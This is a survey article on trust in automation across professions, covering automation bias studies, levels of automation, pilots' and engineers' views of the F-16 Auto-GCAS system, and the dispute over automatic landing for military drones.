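# Trust in automation across professions, and where people are removed from high-stakes decisions

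## What trust in automation means and how it is measured

Trust in automation is a person's willingness to depend on an automated system when its failure could do harm. The system may be an autopilot, a program that reads mammograms or an AI agent that writes and runs code. Research on such trust developed through studies of cockpits and control rooms, where people sometimes depended on machines too much and sometimes too little. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit the controllers could have brought.

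Pilots, military officers, doctors, engineers and researchers give different answers when asked how much they trust automated systems. The question is whether these answers reflect real differences in trust between professions, and whether those differences determine where employers and regulators remove people from high-stakes work. For trust to have that effect, what professionals say about a machine has to predict what they do with it, and what they do with it has to influence whoever decides on staffing. Researchers have tested the first condition directly and found that stated trust only partly predicts behavior.

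Any answer also has to separate a profession's beliefs from its powers, because its members can like a machine and still defend their jurisdiction against it. Professional culture is the training, norms, status rules and beliefs that members of an occupation share. Jurisdiction, in the sociology of professions, is a profession's recognized right to control a kind of work, such as prescribing drugs or commanding an aircraft.

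### Attitude and behavior

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". They use a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behavior if circumstances allow. The behavior here is reliance, meaning whether the person accepts, checks or overrides the system's output, or switches the system off.

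An operator may trust a system but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Lee's earlier experiments with Neville Moray suggested that self-confidence also matters, with people handing over a task when they trust the automation more than they trust themselves. Members of a highly skilled profession could therefore appear to distrust automation when they are only confident in their own ability.

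Calibration is the match between how far people rely on a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See use the word for the match between the system's capability and people's trust, which comes before reliance. Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard terms for the two kinds of mismatch in 1997. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. Disuse is neglect of a system that could have helped, usually caused by frequent false alarms. They used a separate term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the performance of the people left working with it.

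Automation bias is a kind of misuse that produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows the system's wrong advice despite contradictory information, or without checking that information. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic demonstration of automation bias in 1999. In their experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, eighty undergraduates flew a simple flight simulator, tracking a target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always accurate.

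On six of the 100 events the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed the bad advice an average of 3.92 times. In a questionnaire afterwards, they estimated that the aid was about 81 percent reliable, when it was actually 94 percent reliable. They trusted it too little by their own estimates, yet relied on it too much at the critical moments. Students with the aid still got more of the 100 events right overall, 88.67 against 83.68 for the unaided group, so anyone who looked only at total scores would have kept the aid.

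The same pattern appears in hiring. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that people choosing among job candidates showed little bias when they worked alone, but followed a severely biased AI's picks around 90 percent of the time. However, Alberdi (2009) warns that behavior that looks like over-reliance can have several causes, and that the favored remedies, more training or new procedures, do not address all of them.

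Algorithm aversion, the opposite failure, is rejecting a system's advice even though it is right or more accurate than one's own judgment. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms humans overall. The same person can show automation bias with one system and algorithm aversion with another, which is a reason to be wary of calling a whole profession trusting or skeptical.

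### The ten levels of automation

The more a machine does, the more people have to trust it with. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer deciding and acting alone. The table paraphrases the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything, without help |
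| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer gives the person limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if the person asks |
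| 9 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if it determines that it should |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone |

A decision-support system is software that recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person, which corresponds to levels 2 to 4. At level 5, a person must approve an action before the system takes it, which is what people usually mean by a human in the loop. At level 6, the system acts unless a person objects. Removal of the human means that nobody performs, approves or monitors a step that a person used to handle. Level 10 always involves removal, and levels 7 to 9 involve it only if nobody still monitors the step.

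According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, full automation is often the best choice for rigid tasks with a low chance of system failure. The paper treats the choice of level as a social and ethical matter as well as a technical one. The scale ranks formal authority but doesn't measure how closely the person checks the system's work. A reviewer at level 5 who approves everything adds very little to a system that could have run at level 7.

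### Studies that measured both trust and use

Most surveys of professions record attitudes and stop there. A few studies recorded attitudes and then watched what the same people did.

Hass (2019), in *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, asked 244 students to screen 100 photographs of skin for cancer. Students could judge each photograph themselves or let an automated aid do it, and they saw the right answer afterwards either way. Hass set the aid to be right 60 percent of the time, about as often as untrained people had been on the same images in an earlier round, so that neither choice was obviously better. Students let the aid judge somewhat more than a third of the images, though this share varied very widely among students.

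The students' trust ratings from before the task barely predicted who would use the aid. One trust scale explained 3 percent of the variation in use. Questions about this particular aid, which students answered after five practice images, explained 2 percent. A checklist of trust between people and automation had no significant relation to use, and neither did any of the personality traits that Hass measured. When students rated their trust again after the task, the correlation with use rose to .62, but by then they had worked through 100 images with the aid, and their use of it may have shaped their ratings.

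The questionnaires could explain part of the gap. In this sample, the three scales of trust in automation correlated with one another at between 0 and .20, which is very low for scales meant to measure the same thing. Two of them had correlated at .42 in Hass's earlier sample of 349 students but did not correlate in this one. A scale that cannot predict another trust scale is unlikely to predict behavior. It is also unclear whether the students were wrong to use the aid so little. They got 67 percent of the images they kept for themselves right, compared with 60 percent for the aid. Hass interprets their low use of it as resistance because untrained people had done worse than the aid on 56 of the images.

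Studies of students using an unfamiliar aid are especially open to this kind of criticism, so evidence from working professionals counts for more. British rail signalers work with Automated Route Setting, a system that sets routes for timetabled trains and decides which late train goes first. Signalers can block it on a stretch of track, set a route before it does, or turn it off. An observer sat with 21 signalers in four signaling centers, over 24 sessions of 90 minutes, and logged every five seconds whether the signaler was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated. The signalers all had at least five years' experience with the system, and each also filled in a 19-statement questionnaire.

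Their overall trust in the system was neutral. All agreed that it performs well in normal running, but they strongly doubted it during disruption, and most considered it less competent than themselves. Yet only one chose to work without it. A survey would have found lukewarm trust, even though these workers let the system set most of the routes. Their trust fits what Lee and See call functional specificity, meaning that trust depends on what a system can do in each of its functions rather than on a single judgment of the whole system.

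Signalers' stated trust was related to how much they intervened, but not to how much they monitored the screens. Interventions took up 9 percent of their time on average, ranging from 1 to 19 percent. Those who intervened least, compared with colleagues on the same workstation, agreed more strongly that they trusted the system and understood how it worked. These comparisons are fragile because the groups at the two ends of the intervention range had only 13 people in total, and testing 19 statements against three activities should produce about three significant results by chance (nine appeared). One signaler also intervened far more on one smooth day than on another at the same workstation, which a fixed attitude can't explain.

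The largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. In it, 2,784 online workers in the United States checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports and could accept or flag each figure. Each one came with the words "according to the AI", though the researchers had prepared the figures and planted the errors themselves. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about their attitude to AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey.

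Here attitudes did predict behavior, and better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Workers who disliked AI caught more of the wrong figures than workers who liked it. They also flagged more of the correct ones, but were still more accurate overall. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers nor showing people three wrong figures in a row at the start had a meaningful effect. People flagged fewer figures when they also had to type in the correct value. Workers caught 82 percent of garbled digits but 31 percent of the errors they could recognize only by understanding the reporting rules.

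Attitudes may have mattered here, and hardly at all in the skin cancer task, because the tasks differed. Hass's students chose whether to consult an aid and got feedback after every image, so they could learn how it behaved. Beck's workers judged a series of finished answers and never learned whether they had been right, so they may have relied more on their general opinion of AI. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the point in Lee and See's review that a general disposition to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous and matters less as people gain experience. If it is right, survey answers should predict behavior less well for professionals who use a system daily and see its results than for those who rarely find out how a case ended.

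### When skepticism helps

In Beck's experiment, the skeptics were the better reviewers. Whether this is true in a given profession depends on how often the machine is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is.

In a hypothetical example, two people review 1,000 outputs from a system, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Reviewer A overrides 20 of the wrong outputs and 9 of the right ones. Reviewer B is more skeptical and overrides 60 of the wrong outputs and 135 of the right ones. In this example, overriding a wrong output always fixes it, and overriding a right one always makes it wrong.

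| | Machine errors missed | Needless overrides | Errors left | Cost if a missed error counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer A | 80 | 9 | 89 | 809 |
| Reviewer B | 40 | 135 | 175 | 535 |

Measured by the number of errors, A improves on the machine and B makes things much worse. An employer who looked only at that count would drop B and might conclude that human review makes results worse. Now suppose a missed machine error does *k* times as much harm as a needless override. A's total harm is then 80*k* + 9 and B's is 40*k* + 135. B is better than no reviewer once *k* exceeds 2.25, and better than A once *k* exceeds 3.15. When *k* is 10, B's total is 535, compared with 809 for A.

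The machine's error rate can also reverse the ranking. Suppose Reviewer A still catches 20 percent of wrong outputs and spoils 1 percent of right ones, while Reviewer B catches 60 percent and spoils 15 percent. If both kinds of mistake count equally, B does better once the system is wrong in more than about 26 percent of cases. In the study by Beck and colleagues, four of the seven figures that counted toward workers' scores were wrong, which is far above that threshold. At that error rate, Reviewer A would get 54 percent right and Reviewer B 71 percent. The advantage the study found for skeptics was therefore measured with a very unreliable system, and it might well reverse with a good one.

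So one can judge a profession's skepticism only by considering the harms it guards against. A doctor who overrides a cancer-detection program too often sends healthy people for more tests, and one who overrides it too seldom misses tumors. Few people would consider these harms equally bad. The patient, the hospital that pays for the tests and the doctor who answers for a missed tumor may each set a different ratio, *k*, between the two harms. Members of two professions could agree on a machine's accuracy and both be right to override it at very different rates.

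### What makes professions hard to compare

Almost no studies have given members of several professions the same system, task, consequences of error and questionnaire, which would be the ideal way to compare their trust. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, noted that earlier studies had not compared trust across domains within a single study, even though the leading theories gave reason to expect differences. When airline pilots in an attitude survey express less trust than army cadets do in an experiment on AI targeting advice, the gap may come from the people, the machine, the stakes or the wording of the questions, and the numbers alone are not enough to separate these causes.

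The effect of occupation is also hard to separate from that of experience. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did. They class this as a cultural difference between groups of workers, but explain it by the pilots' familiarity with automation. If familiarity is the cause, "pilot culture" is the wrong name for it, and any profession that uses good systems for a few years should move toward the pilots' view. Differences within a group can also be as large as those between groups. Parasuraman and Riley gave large individual differences as one reason the use of automation is hard to predict, and the differences among the signalers, who had the same job and the same system, support this.

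People who score as more complacent on a questionnaire can even be better at detecting automation failures. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment that used a scale of complacency toward automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the people who scored as more complacent detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while the less complacent detected 18.7 percent. A profession's high score on such a scale could therefore reflect either carelessness or good knowledge of its machines.

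Survey results also depend on who responds. In Beck's experiment, the workers who never took the attitude survey performed like the survey-takers who favored AI, and the skeptics who caught the most errors were a minority of everyone who did the task. Surveys of pilots or doctors have the same weakness, because those with strong views about a machine have the most reason to reply.

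## Fighter pilots and engineers judging the same collision-avoidance system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is software in the F-16 fighter that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, steers it clear and returns control to the pilot. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious from high acceleration. According to US Air Force statistics quoted in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL).

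Researchers asked test pilots who had flown Auto-GCAS and engineers who had worked on it how much control they would give it. This is one of the few cases in which two professions have judged the same machine. The Air Force also took thirty years to put the system into service, so readers can compare the pilots' and engineers' trust in it with the decisions of the people who paid for it.

### From terrain map to recovery

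Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, break the system's work into five steps:

1. It places the aircraft on a digital terrain map, using the aircraft's navigation system.
2. It projects the aircraft's path forward over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby terrain from the aircraft's position and current maneuver.
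4. It compares the projected path with the profile to determine whether a collision is imminent.
5. If one is, it performs a recovery at the last second and returns control as soon as the danger has passed.

Auto-GCAS recovers the aircraft by rolling it to wings level and then pulling up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. Two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move toward each other as the danger grows and meet when the recovery starts. The pilot can override the system or switch it off. It sits at about level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with an element of level 6 because a conscious pilot has a brief chance to object. When the pilot is unconscious, nobody monitors the recovery, so the human is fully removed for those few seconds.

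The designers followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision came last because pilots had turned off earlier warning systems over false alarms, and a system cannot prevent crashes when it is off. Suppose a version that reacted earlier could prevent every crash, but one pilot in ten switched it off out of annoyance. If all pilots were equally likely to crash, it would prevent 90 percent of crashes. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the accidents in the historical record, so their version would do better as long as nearly everyone left it on.

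### The 1.5-second limit

To follow the second rule, the designers had to know when a pilot would consider a recovery too early. Previous efforts had tried to define that point by height above the ground, but this team used time. In test flights, pilots flew toward terrain under different conditions, pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort, and then rated how anxious they had been when they did so. The ratings helped show whether a pilot had pulled up sooner or later than intended.

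The team concluded that pilots will accept an automatic recovery if it is aggressive and timely. An aggressive recovery uses much of the aircraft's ability to maneuver. A timely one starts no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when an aggressive recovery would still clear the ground. The engineers called this interval the nuisance budget. It is the same for every type of aircraft because the definition of aggressive already accounts for differences in how aircraft handle.

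The 1.5-second limit also restricted how inaccurate the system could be. Terrain maps, sensors and predictions of the aircraft's path all contain errors, so a safe design starts the recovery a little early to allow for them. The margins for all these errors together had to fit within that limit.

This limit led the engineers to automate the recovery instead of leaving it to the pilot. Earlier research had found that even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to respond to a warning with a consistently proper recovery, so a useful warning must come at least half a second earlier than the budget allows. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system can be free of nuisance warnings, and that the designer must automate the recovery to eliminate the pilot's reaction time. A warning also can't help an unconscious pilot.

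The half-second argument is a little weaker than it looks, because the test flights measured when pilots would pull up themselves, and pilots might tolerate an early warning more easily than an early loss of the controls. The stronger evidence against relying on warnings came from a later Pentagon study, which found that the rate of these crashes had not fallen even though the services had added many warning systems.

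### Fifteen engineers and fifteen test pilots

Before the system entered service, the researchers surveyed 15 engineers and 15 experimental test pilots, and interviewed most of them. They asked each group for the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with in Auto-GCAS. Eighty percent of the engineers chose level 7, at which the computer acts and then tells the person. Niedober and colleagues report that 65 percent of the pilots chose the same level, while *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, the paper on the pilots by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, gives 64 percent.

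The engineers also predicted what pilots would answer. Their most common prediction, made by 46 percent, was level 7, which was also the pilots' most common answer. Niedober and colleagues take this as a sign that the engineers understood the pilots' needs, but more than half of the engineers predicted something else.

The gap between the professions is too small to mean much in samples of this size. Twelve of the 15 engineers chose level 7. The pilots' 64 percent would match 9 out of 14, if one pilot skipped the question. In that case, two groups with identical views would differ by at least this much about 43 percent of the time. With 15 people in each group, the difference would have been statistically significant by the usual test only if 5 or fewer pilots had chosen level 7. The study could detect a very large disagreement between the professions and found none, but it could easily have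 missed a moderate one.

How the participants were chosen matters more than how many there were. All the pilots had flown the system at least once, and they had a median of 2.5 years' experience with it. Thirteen of the engineers were flight test engineers who had worked on it for between one and 20 years. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that choosing such people may have made the results too positive, and they note that the pilots with the least exposure accepted the lowest levels of automation. Mark Skoog of NASA, a co-author of both papers, had also written technical reports on the system. The samples can show that people trained to stay in command may accept a machine that takes the controls without their permission, but not how common this is among F-16 pilots or whether engineers in general trust automation more than pilots do.

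Engineers and pilots also marked a chart of their trust in the system against its capability, once for when they first heard of it and once for the present. On average, both groups started with too little trust and moved toward the line where trust matches capability, but stopped slightly short of it. Both called this remaining gap "healthy skepticism". Because participants estimated the system's capability themselves, the chart shows only whether they thought their trust was well calibrated.

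The two professions gave similar ratings but somewhat different reasons for them. Engineers said that they were responsible for the pilots' lives and tried to make up for not flying themselves with meticulous data. They said that test results determined their final trust and first impressions hardly mattered. Pilots also described skepticism as part of their training, but said that their good opinion of the engineers and managers raised their trust before they flew with the system. They were also more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it. This is perhaps the best evidence of a cultural difference in either study, though it relies on how each profession described itself.

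*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), which drew on the same interviews, found that the pilots valued the lack of false alarms most. The system's reliability in tests, the chevrons and the familiar recovery maneuver also contributed to their trust. These are mostly properties of the machine, and the same pilots could have been much more hostile to another design.

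The pilots disagreed about the chevrons. Those who test aircraft during development typically wanted them off by default, while those who test aircraft for operational use wanted them on. Supporters said the display let a pilot pull up before the system did. Opponents worried that pilots would use it to judge how low they could fly. The worry had some basis, since three of the 15 pilots said that Auto-GCAS would change the way pilots fly, and one reported flying lower more comfortably with it. Relying on the system to fly lower would be misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, and it could cancel some of the safety gain.

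Several pilots told the interviewers that the system would be good for their colleagues but did not mention their own safety. Koltai and colleagues connect this with the supreme confidence that fighter pilots need in combat, and warn that this confidence could keep pilots from using the system. A pilot may approve of level 7 for the fleet but believe that he or she will never need it.

### Why fielding took thirty years

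Air Force and Army researchers have blamed pilots for the delay. *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* (Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, 2017) states that Auto-GCAS "met fierce resistance from the pilot community" and presents its late arrival as a case of distrust that led to deaths. The paper does not identify which pilots resisted or show that their objections delayed a particular decision. The history that Niedober and colleagues compiled suggests that money was at least as important a cause of the delay.

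| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Work begins on a version that covers limited flight conditions and senses the ground by radar |
| 1990–92 | New versions use a digital terrain map |
| 1996 | Air Force money for further development runs out, and the team looks for partners abroad |
| 1997 | Sweden joins, and test flights establish the nuisance limit |
| 1998 | A version that covers the full range of flight is tested |
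| 2000–01 | The team demonstrates the system to the Pentagon and Air Combat Command |
| 2003 | The Secretary of Defense orders all services to halve mishaps |
| 2005–06 | The Defense Safety Oversight Council makes the business case for the system |
| 2006–07 | The council invests $2.5 million to start a new program |
| 2008–10 | The program completes research and testing |
| 2011–14 | Engineers integrate the system into production F-16s, and it enters service |

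Some of the thirty-year delay was unavoidable. The team had no version that covered the full range of flight until 1998, and the years from 2006 to 2014 went largely into preparing the system for ordinary aircraft. Technical problems explain less of the delay between 1998 and 2006. Even before 1998, progress was slow partly because, until 1997, the Air Force treated Auto-GCAS as support equipment for other tests rather than a main area of research.

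Niedober and colleagues call the 2003 order a major turning point. It gave senior officials a target, and the business case that followed found that fighters could meet it only with Auto-GCAS. The council's money came soon afterwards, though neither case study reports that pilots changed their minds in those years.

Test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that combat systems often had a higher funding priority than safety systems. Some people in the Air Force also believed that "CFIT weeds out the weak" (CFIT is controlled flight into terrain). They thought good pilots don't crash and so don't need the system. Its promoters responded by presenting it as a way to improve combat ability as well as safety. The preference for combat systems seems to have continued after the decision to field Auto-GCAS. AFRL reports that the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety later recommended requirements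 that would "give greater priority to human safety", including systems to avoid collisions.

Pilots and budget holders objected to Auto-GCAS for different reasons. Pilots disliked losing control of the aircraft and feared that the system would interfere with their missions, and once it was in service they could switch it off. Budget holders could keep it out of the aircraft altogether, and even those who were certain that it worked might have preferred to buy a better radar.

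The groups overlap because many senior officers are former pilots. The test pilots thought that some older pilots, including those now in administrative posts, might be the slowest to trust the system. Former pilots in senior posts could therefore have delayed Auto-GCAS because they still held the profession's beliefs. The same possibility arises with the Air Force's resistance to automatic landing for drones. For Auto-GCAS, it is only a possibility, since the evidence about senior officers comes from test pilots describing other people.

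Brill and colleagues also discuss an Army Black Hawk helicopter that crashed near Navarre, Florida, in March 2015, killing eleven people. The crew had set up the automatic hover but engaged it far too late. Distrust could explain the delay, but the crew had been disoriented since shortly after takeoff, and even a crew that trusted the system would have little reason to use it if they did not realize how much trouble they were in.

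### Operational pilots after 2014

The test pilots' approval did not show how ordinary squadrons would react. After the system entered service, 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots answered an online survey about their attitudes to it and a number of psychological factors. Their trust was related to their own characteristics, what they had learned about the system, and the situation, much as in earlier laboratory research. These results help explain why some pilots trust the system more than others, but they cannot be used to compare fighter pilots' trust with that of engineers or doctors, who did not take the survey.

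Only about 12 percent of the pilots, or roughly 17 people, had experienced an activation. The others had to base their trust on training, test results and what they heard from colleagues, so the system's reputation mattered a lot, even though it could be wrong. During testing, Koltai and colleagues had come across gossip that the system did not work, based on crashes of aircraft that did not have it. They had also come across pilots who believed they had flown with it when they had flown with something else.

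A longer field study followed. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a four-year plan to track how operational pilots' trust develops and to record their experiences and concerns. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first-year results, which draw on semistructured interviews with F-16 pilots. In *Performance wing team researches human-machine trust* (Giardina, 2016), Joseph Lyons, an Air Force researcher who worked on both the test-pilot study and the field study, said that pilots had not really liked the idea of a system that takes full control, but had learned to appreciate that it can save their lives and "does not interfere very often". Lyons works for the laboratory that helped develop the system, so he is not a neutral source. Still, if he is right, pilots'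 attitudes changed within about two years of the system entering service, while their training and self-image presumably stayed much the same.

Pilots who approve of one system may not approve of the next. Researchers have since interviewed more than 160 fighter pilots about what might stop them from trusting two future technologies, an automatic system for avoiding collisions between aircraft and an autonomous wingman. *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* reports that 13 pilots differed widely in their views of cockpit technology and monitoring. Two with experience of private flying suggested that private pilots would be more open to a system that helps a disoriented pilot. One of them said that in a light aircraft "I don't have two yellow handles to pull", referring to an ejection seat. Two pilots' remarks are weak evidence, but they suggest that pilots' willingness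 to accept help depends partly on what else could save them.

### Pilots saved and the spread to other aircraft

The latest published count is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave the figures at a conference, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). They may be out of date, because EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*, whose most recent incident is from March 2021, gives the same number of F-16s. Either the system has saved no more F-16s in years, or the count hasn't been updated.

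Counting saves also requires a judgment about what would have happened without the system. The Air Force Safety Center credits a different version of the system, on the F-22 fighter, with three further saves, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one of them. In that case, in June 2020, a disoriented pilot over Alaska had rolled past 90 degrees and was diving at about 600 miles per hour when the software pulled the aircraft out of the dive. In one of the disputed cases, from 2016, the system only sounded a warning, and the pilot recovered by hand. The Safety Center counted it because the pilot had not noticed the descent and would probably have hit the water or gone below the permitted height. Warnings can evidently save a conscious pilot, though they cannot prevent every crash.

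EurAsian Times reported that all active F-22s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s had some version of the system. According to Lockheed Martin, the F-35 program office expected it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the F-35 fleet. The US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-warfare aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's Defense Ministry signed a contract in December 2026, worth tens of millions of dollars, to equip its F-16s.

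The developers have also built the system for avoiding collisions between aircraft and combined it with Auto-GCAS (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). Pilots will have to learn to trust the aircraft-to-aircraft system in a harder setting, since fighters often fly close to one another on purpose.

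## Landing drones in the US Air Force and the US Army

Automatic landing takes over a task that pilots do on every flight, whereas Auto-GCAS takes the controls from a fighter pilot for a few seconds in an emergency. In the 2000s the US Air Force and the US Army flew related drones, but Air Force pilots landed the Predator by hand, while the Army's newer drones landed themselves under the supervision of enlisted soldiers. In 2009 the Pentagon's head of acquisition, John Young, blamed the Air Force's heavy losses of Predators partly on its refusal to automate. If he was right, pilots' attachment to flying kept people doing a task that a machine did better.

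### How each service landed its drones

A Predator pilot sat in a ground control station and flew with a joystick, rudder pedals and a forward camera with a 30-degree field of view (Williams, 2004, *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*). Brigadier General Guy Walsh, who commanded a wing at Kandahar in Afghanistan, compared the view to looking through a soda straw. In Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes*, he said the aircraft was hardest to handle at the end of a mission, when it was very light and crosswinds could be strong.

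Each flight needed two crews. A crew near the runway handled takeoff over a direct radio link, then handed the aircraft to a crew in Nevada, who flew the mission by satellite and handed it back for landing. Munguia explains in *SLR* that the satellite link was too slow for landing by hand.

The Army's Shadow, a small surveillance drone, and its Sky Warrior, a Predator variant later renamed the Gray Eagle, used the Tactical Automatic Landing System. A ground radar tracks a transponder on the aircraft, and software sends speed, pitch and roll commands to keep it on its glide slope. If a gust pushes the aircraft outside set limits, the software breaks off the approach and starts another. Shadow operators could not see the landing, so they waited for an observer outside to report touchdown, then stopped the engine.

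The Air Force also required its drone operators to be officers who had qualified in crewed aircraft, while the Army used enlisted specialists with no such experience, according to The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual*. Buchanan (2010), in *Joint Doctrine for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, traces the services' arrangements to different ideas of what aircraft are for. Air Force doctrine puts all aircraft in a theater under one air commander, who can send them wherever they are needed most. Army doctrine gives drones to divisions so that ground commanders can use them immediately. A division running its own drones in the field has few pilots to spare, which probably made automatic landing more attractive to the Army.

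The Air Force also didn't design its arrangement from scratch. The Predator first flew in 1994, but the Air Force didn't control the whole program until 1997. The Pentagon had bought the aircraft as a technology demonstration and rushed it into use, which affected the design of the control station and the training, according to research reviewed in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018). Hand landing may have been partly a leftover from the prototype.

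### The 2009 dispute

At his last meeting with reporters, on April 27, 2009, Young said he had told the Air Force to "move as fast as possible to auto-land" and added that "it will not surprise you that the Air Force is resisting this" (*Young Slams AF Over UAVs*, 2009). He told Stars and Stripes and other outlets that the Air Force had left automatic landing out of its budget despite losing a third of its Predators.

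His spokesman, Chris Isleib, then corrected some of the numbers. The Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 in Class A mishaps, the most serious category. Investigators attributed 36 percent of these losses, or about 23, to human error, and they attributed many of those errors to problems with the ground station. About 15 percent of the losses, or 10, happened during landing.

So even a perfect automatic landing system would have saved about 10 of the 65. Young gave reporters a similar estimate, saying it could have prevented "probably a sixth" of the losses. Defense Daily, which quoted him, nevertheless opened its report by linking the lack of automatic landing to the loss of a third of the fleet in crash landings, more than six times the official number of landing losses.

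Young's office expected automatic landing and better ground stations together to cut the mishap rate by 25 percent. Landings accounted for only 15 percent of losses, so at least 10 of those 25 points would presumably have had to come from the ground stations. Predators cost $3 million to $4 million each, so the ten lost in landing over about 15 years were worth $30 million to $40 million. The Pentagon had no estimate of the cost of equipping the fleet, so Young could not show that automatic landing would pay for itself.

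Young's comparison with the Army was even weaker. He said the Army had lost "an insignificant fraction" of its drones, but Isleib admitted that the Pentagon did not have similar crash data for the Shadow. Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out the omission. The Army had not kept comparable records for long, because until shortly before 2004 it classed drones as vehicles and treated their crashes as ground accidents.

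Malenic's *Air Force Defends Against Criticism On Drone Losses* reports that an officer who coordinated the Air Force's drone programs replied that the service was working to reduce crash landings and would eventually add automatic landing to its large drones.

The Air Force had a better defense in the timing of its budget. Its May 2009 budget document, *Predator Development/Fielding* (2009), shows that it planned to stop buying Predators after fiscal 2009. It was moving to the Reaper, a larger drone from the same manufacturer, so it had less reason to redesign the Predator. However, the same document lists $126 million for modifying Predators in fiscal 2010, and the Predator stayed in service until 2018, so there was money for upgrades and time to benefit from them. The planned change of aircraft also doesn't explain why crews kept landing the Reaper by hand.

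The Air Force was also resisting Young's office over a Pentagon order to merge its Predator program with the Army's Sky Warrior program. The Pentagon thought the merger would save $400 million. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Implementation of the Predator/Sky Warrior Acquisition Decision Memorandum Dated May 19, 2008* (2010) found that the Air Force "was not committed" to the merger and had chosen an all-Reaper fleet instead. Some of what Young saw as resistance to automation may have been reluctance to share a program with the Army.

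### Accident records

Williams sorted military drone accidents by cause, using Army records from 1989 to 2004, Navy records from 1986 to 2002 and Air Force records from 1999 to 2003.

| Drone and service | Landing method | Accidents | Involving human factors | Crew errors in landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter, Army | By hand, from beside the runway | 32 | 15 | 7 |
| Shadow, Army | Automatic | 24 | 5 | 0 |
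| Pioneer, Navy | By hand, from outside the control station | 239 | 68 | 46 |
| Predator, Air Force | By hand, from the control station | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| Global Hawk, Air Force | Automatic | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The comparison between the Army's two drones partly supports Young. The Hunter's landing pilot stood by the runway with a controller like those used for model aircraft, and had to reverse left and right whenever the aircraft flew toward them. Landing errors contributed to 7 of the Hunter's 32 accidents. They contributed to none of the Shadow's 24 accidents, but the Shadow's automatic landing system failed in 6 of them, a slightly larger share.

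In 12 Predator accidents, crews made only one landing error. Six of the accidents involved procedural errors. In one, a crew carried out a checklist in the wrong order while handing the aircraft from one control station to another. They turned off both the engine and the stability system, and the aircraft dived into the ground. Satellite delay indirectly added to the risk of such errors because it made handovers between crews a routine part of every flight.

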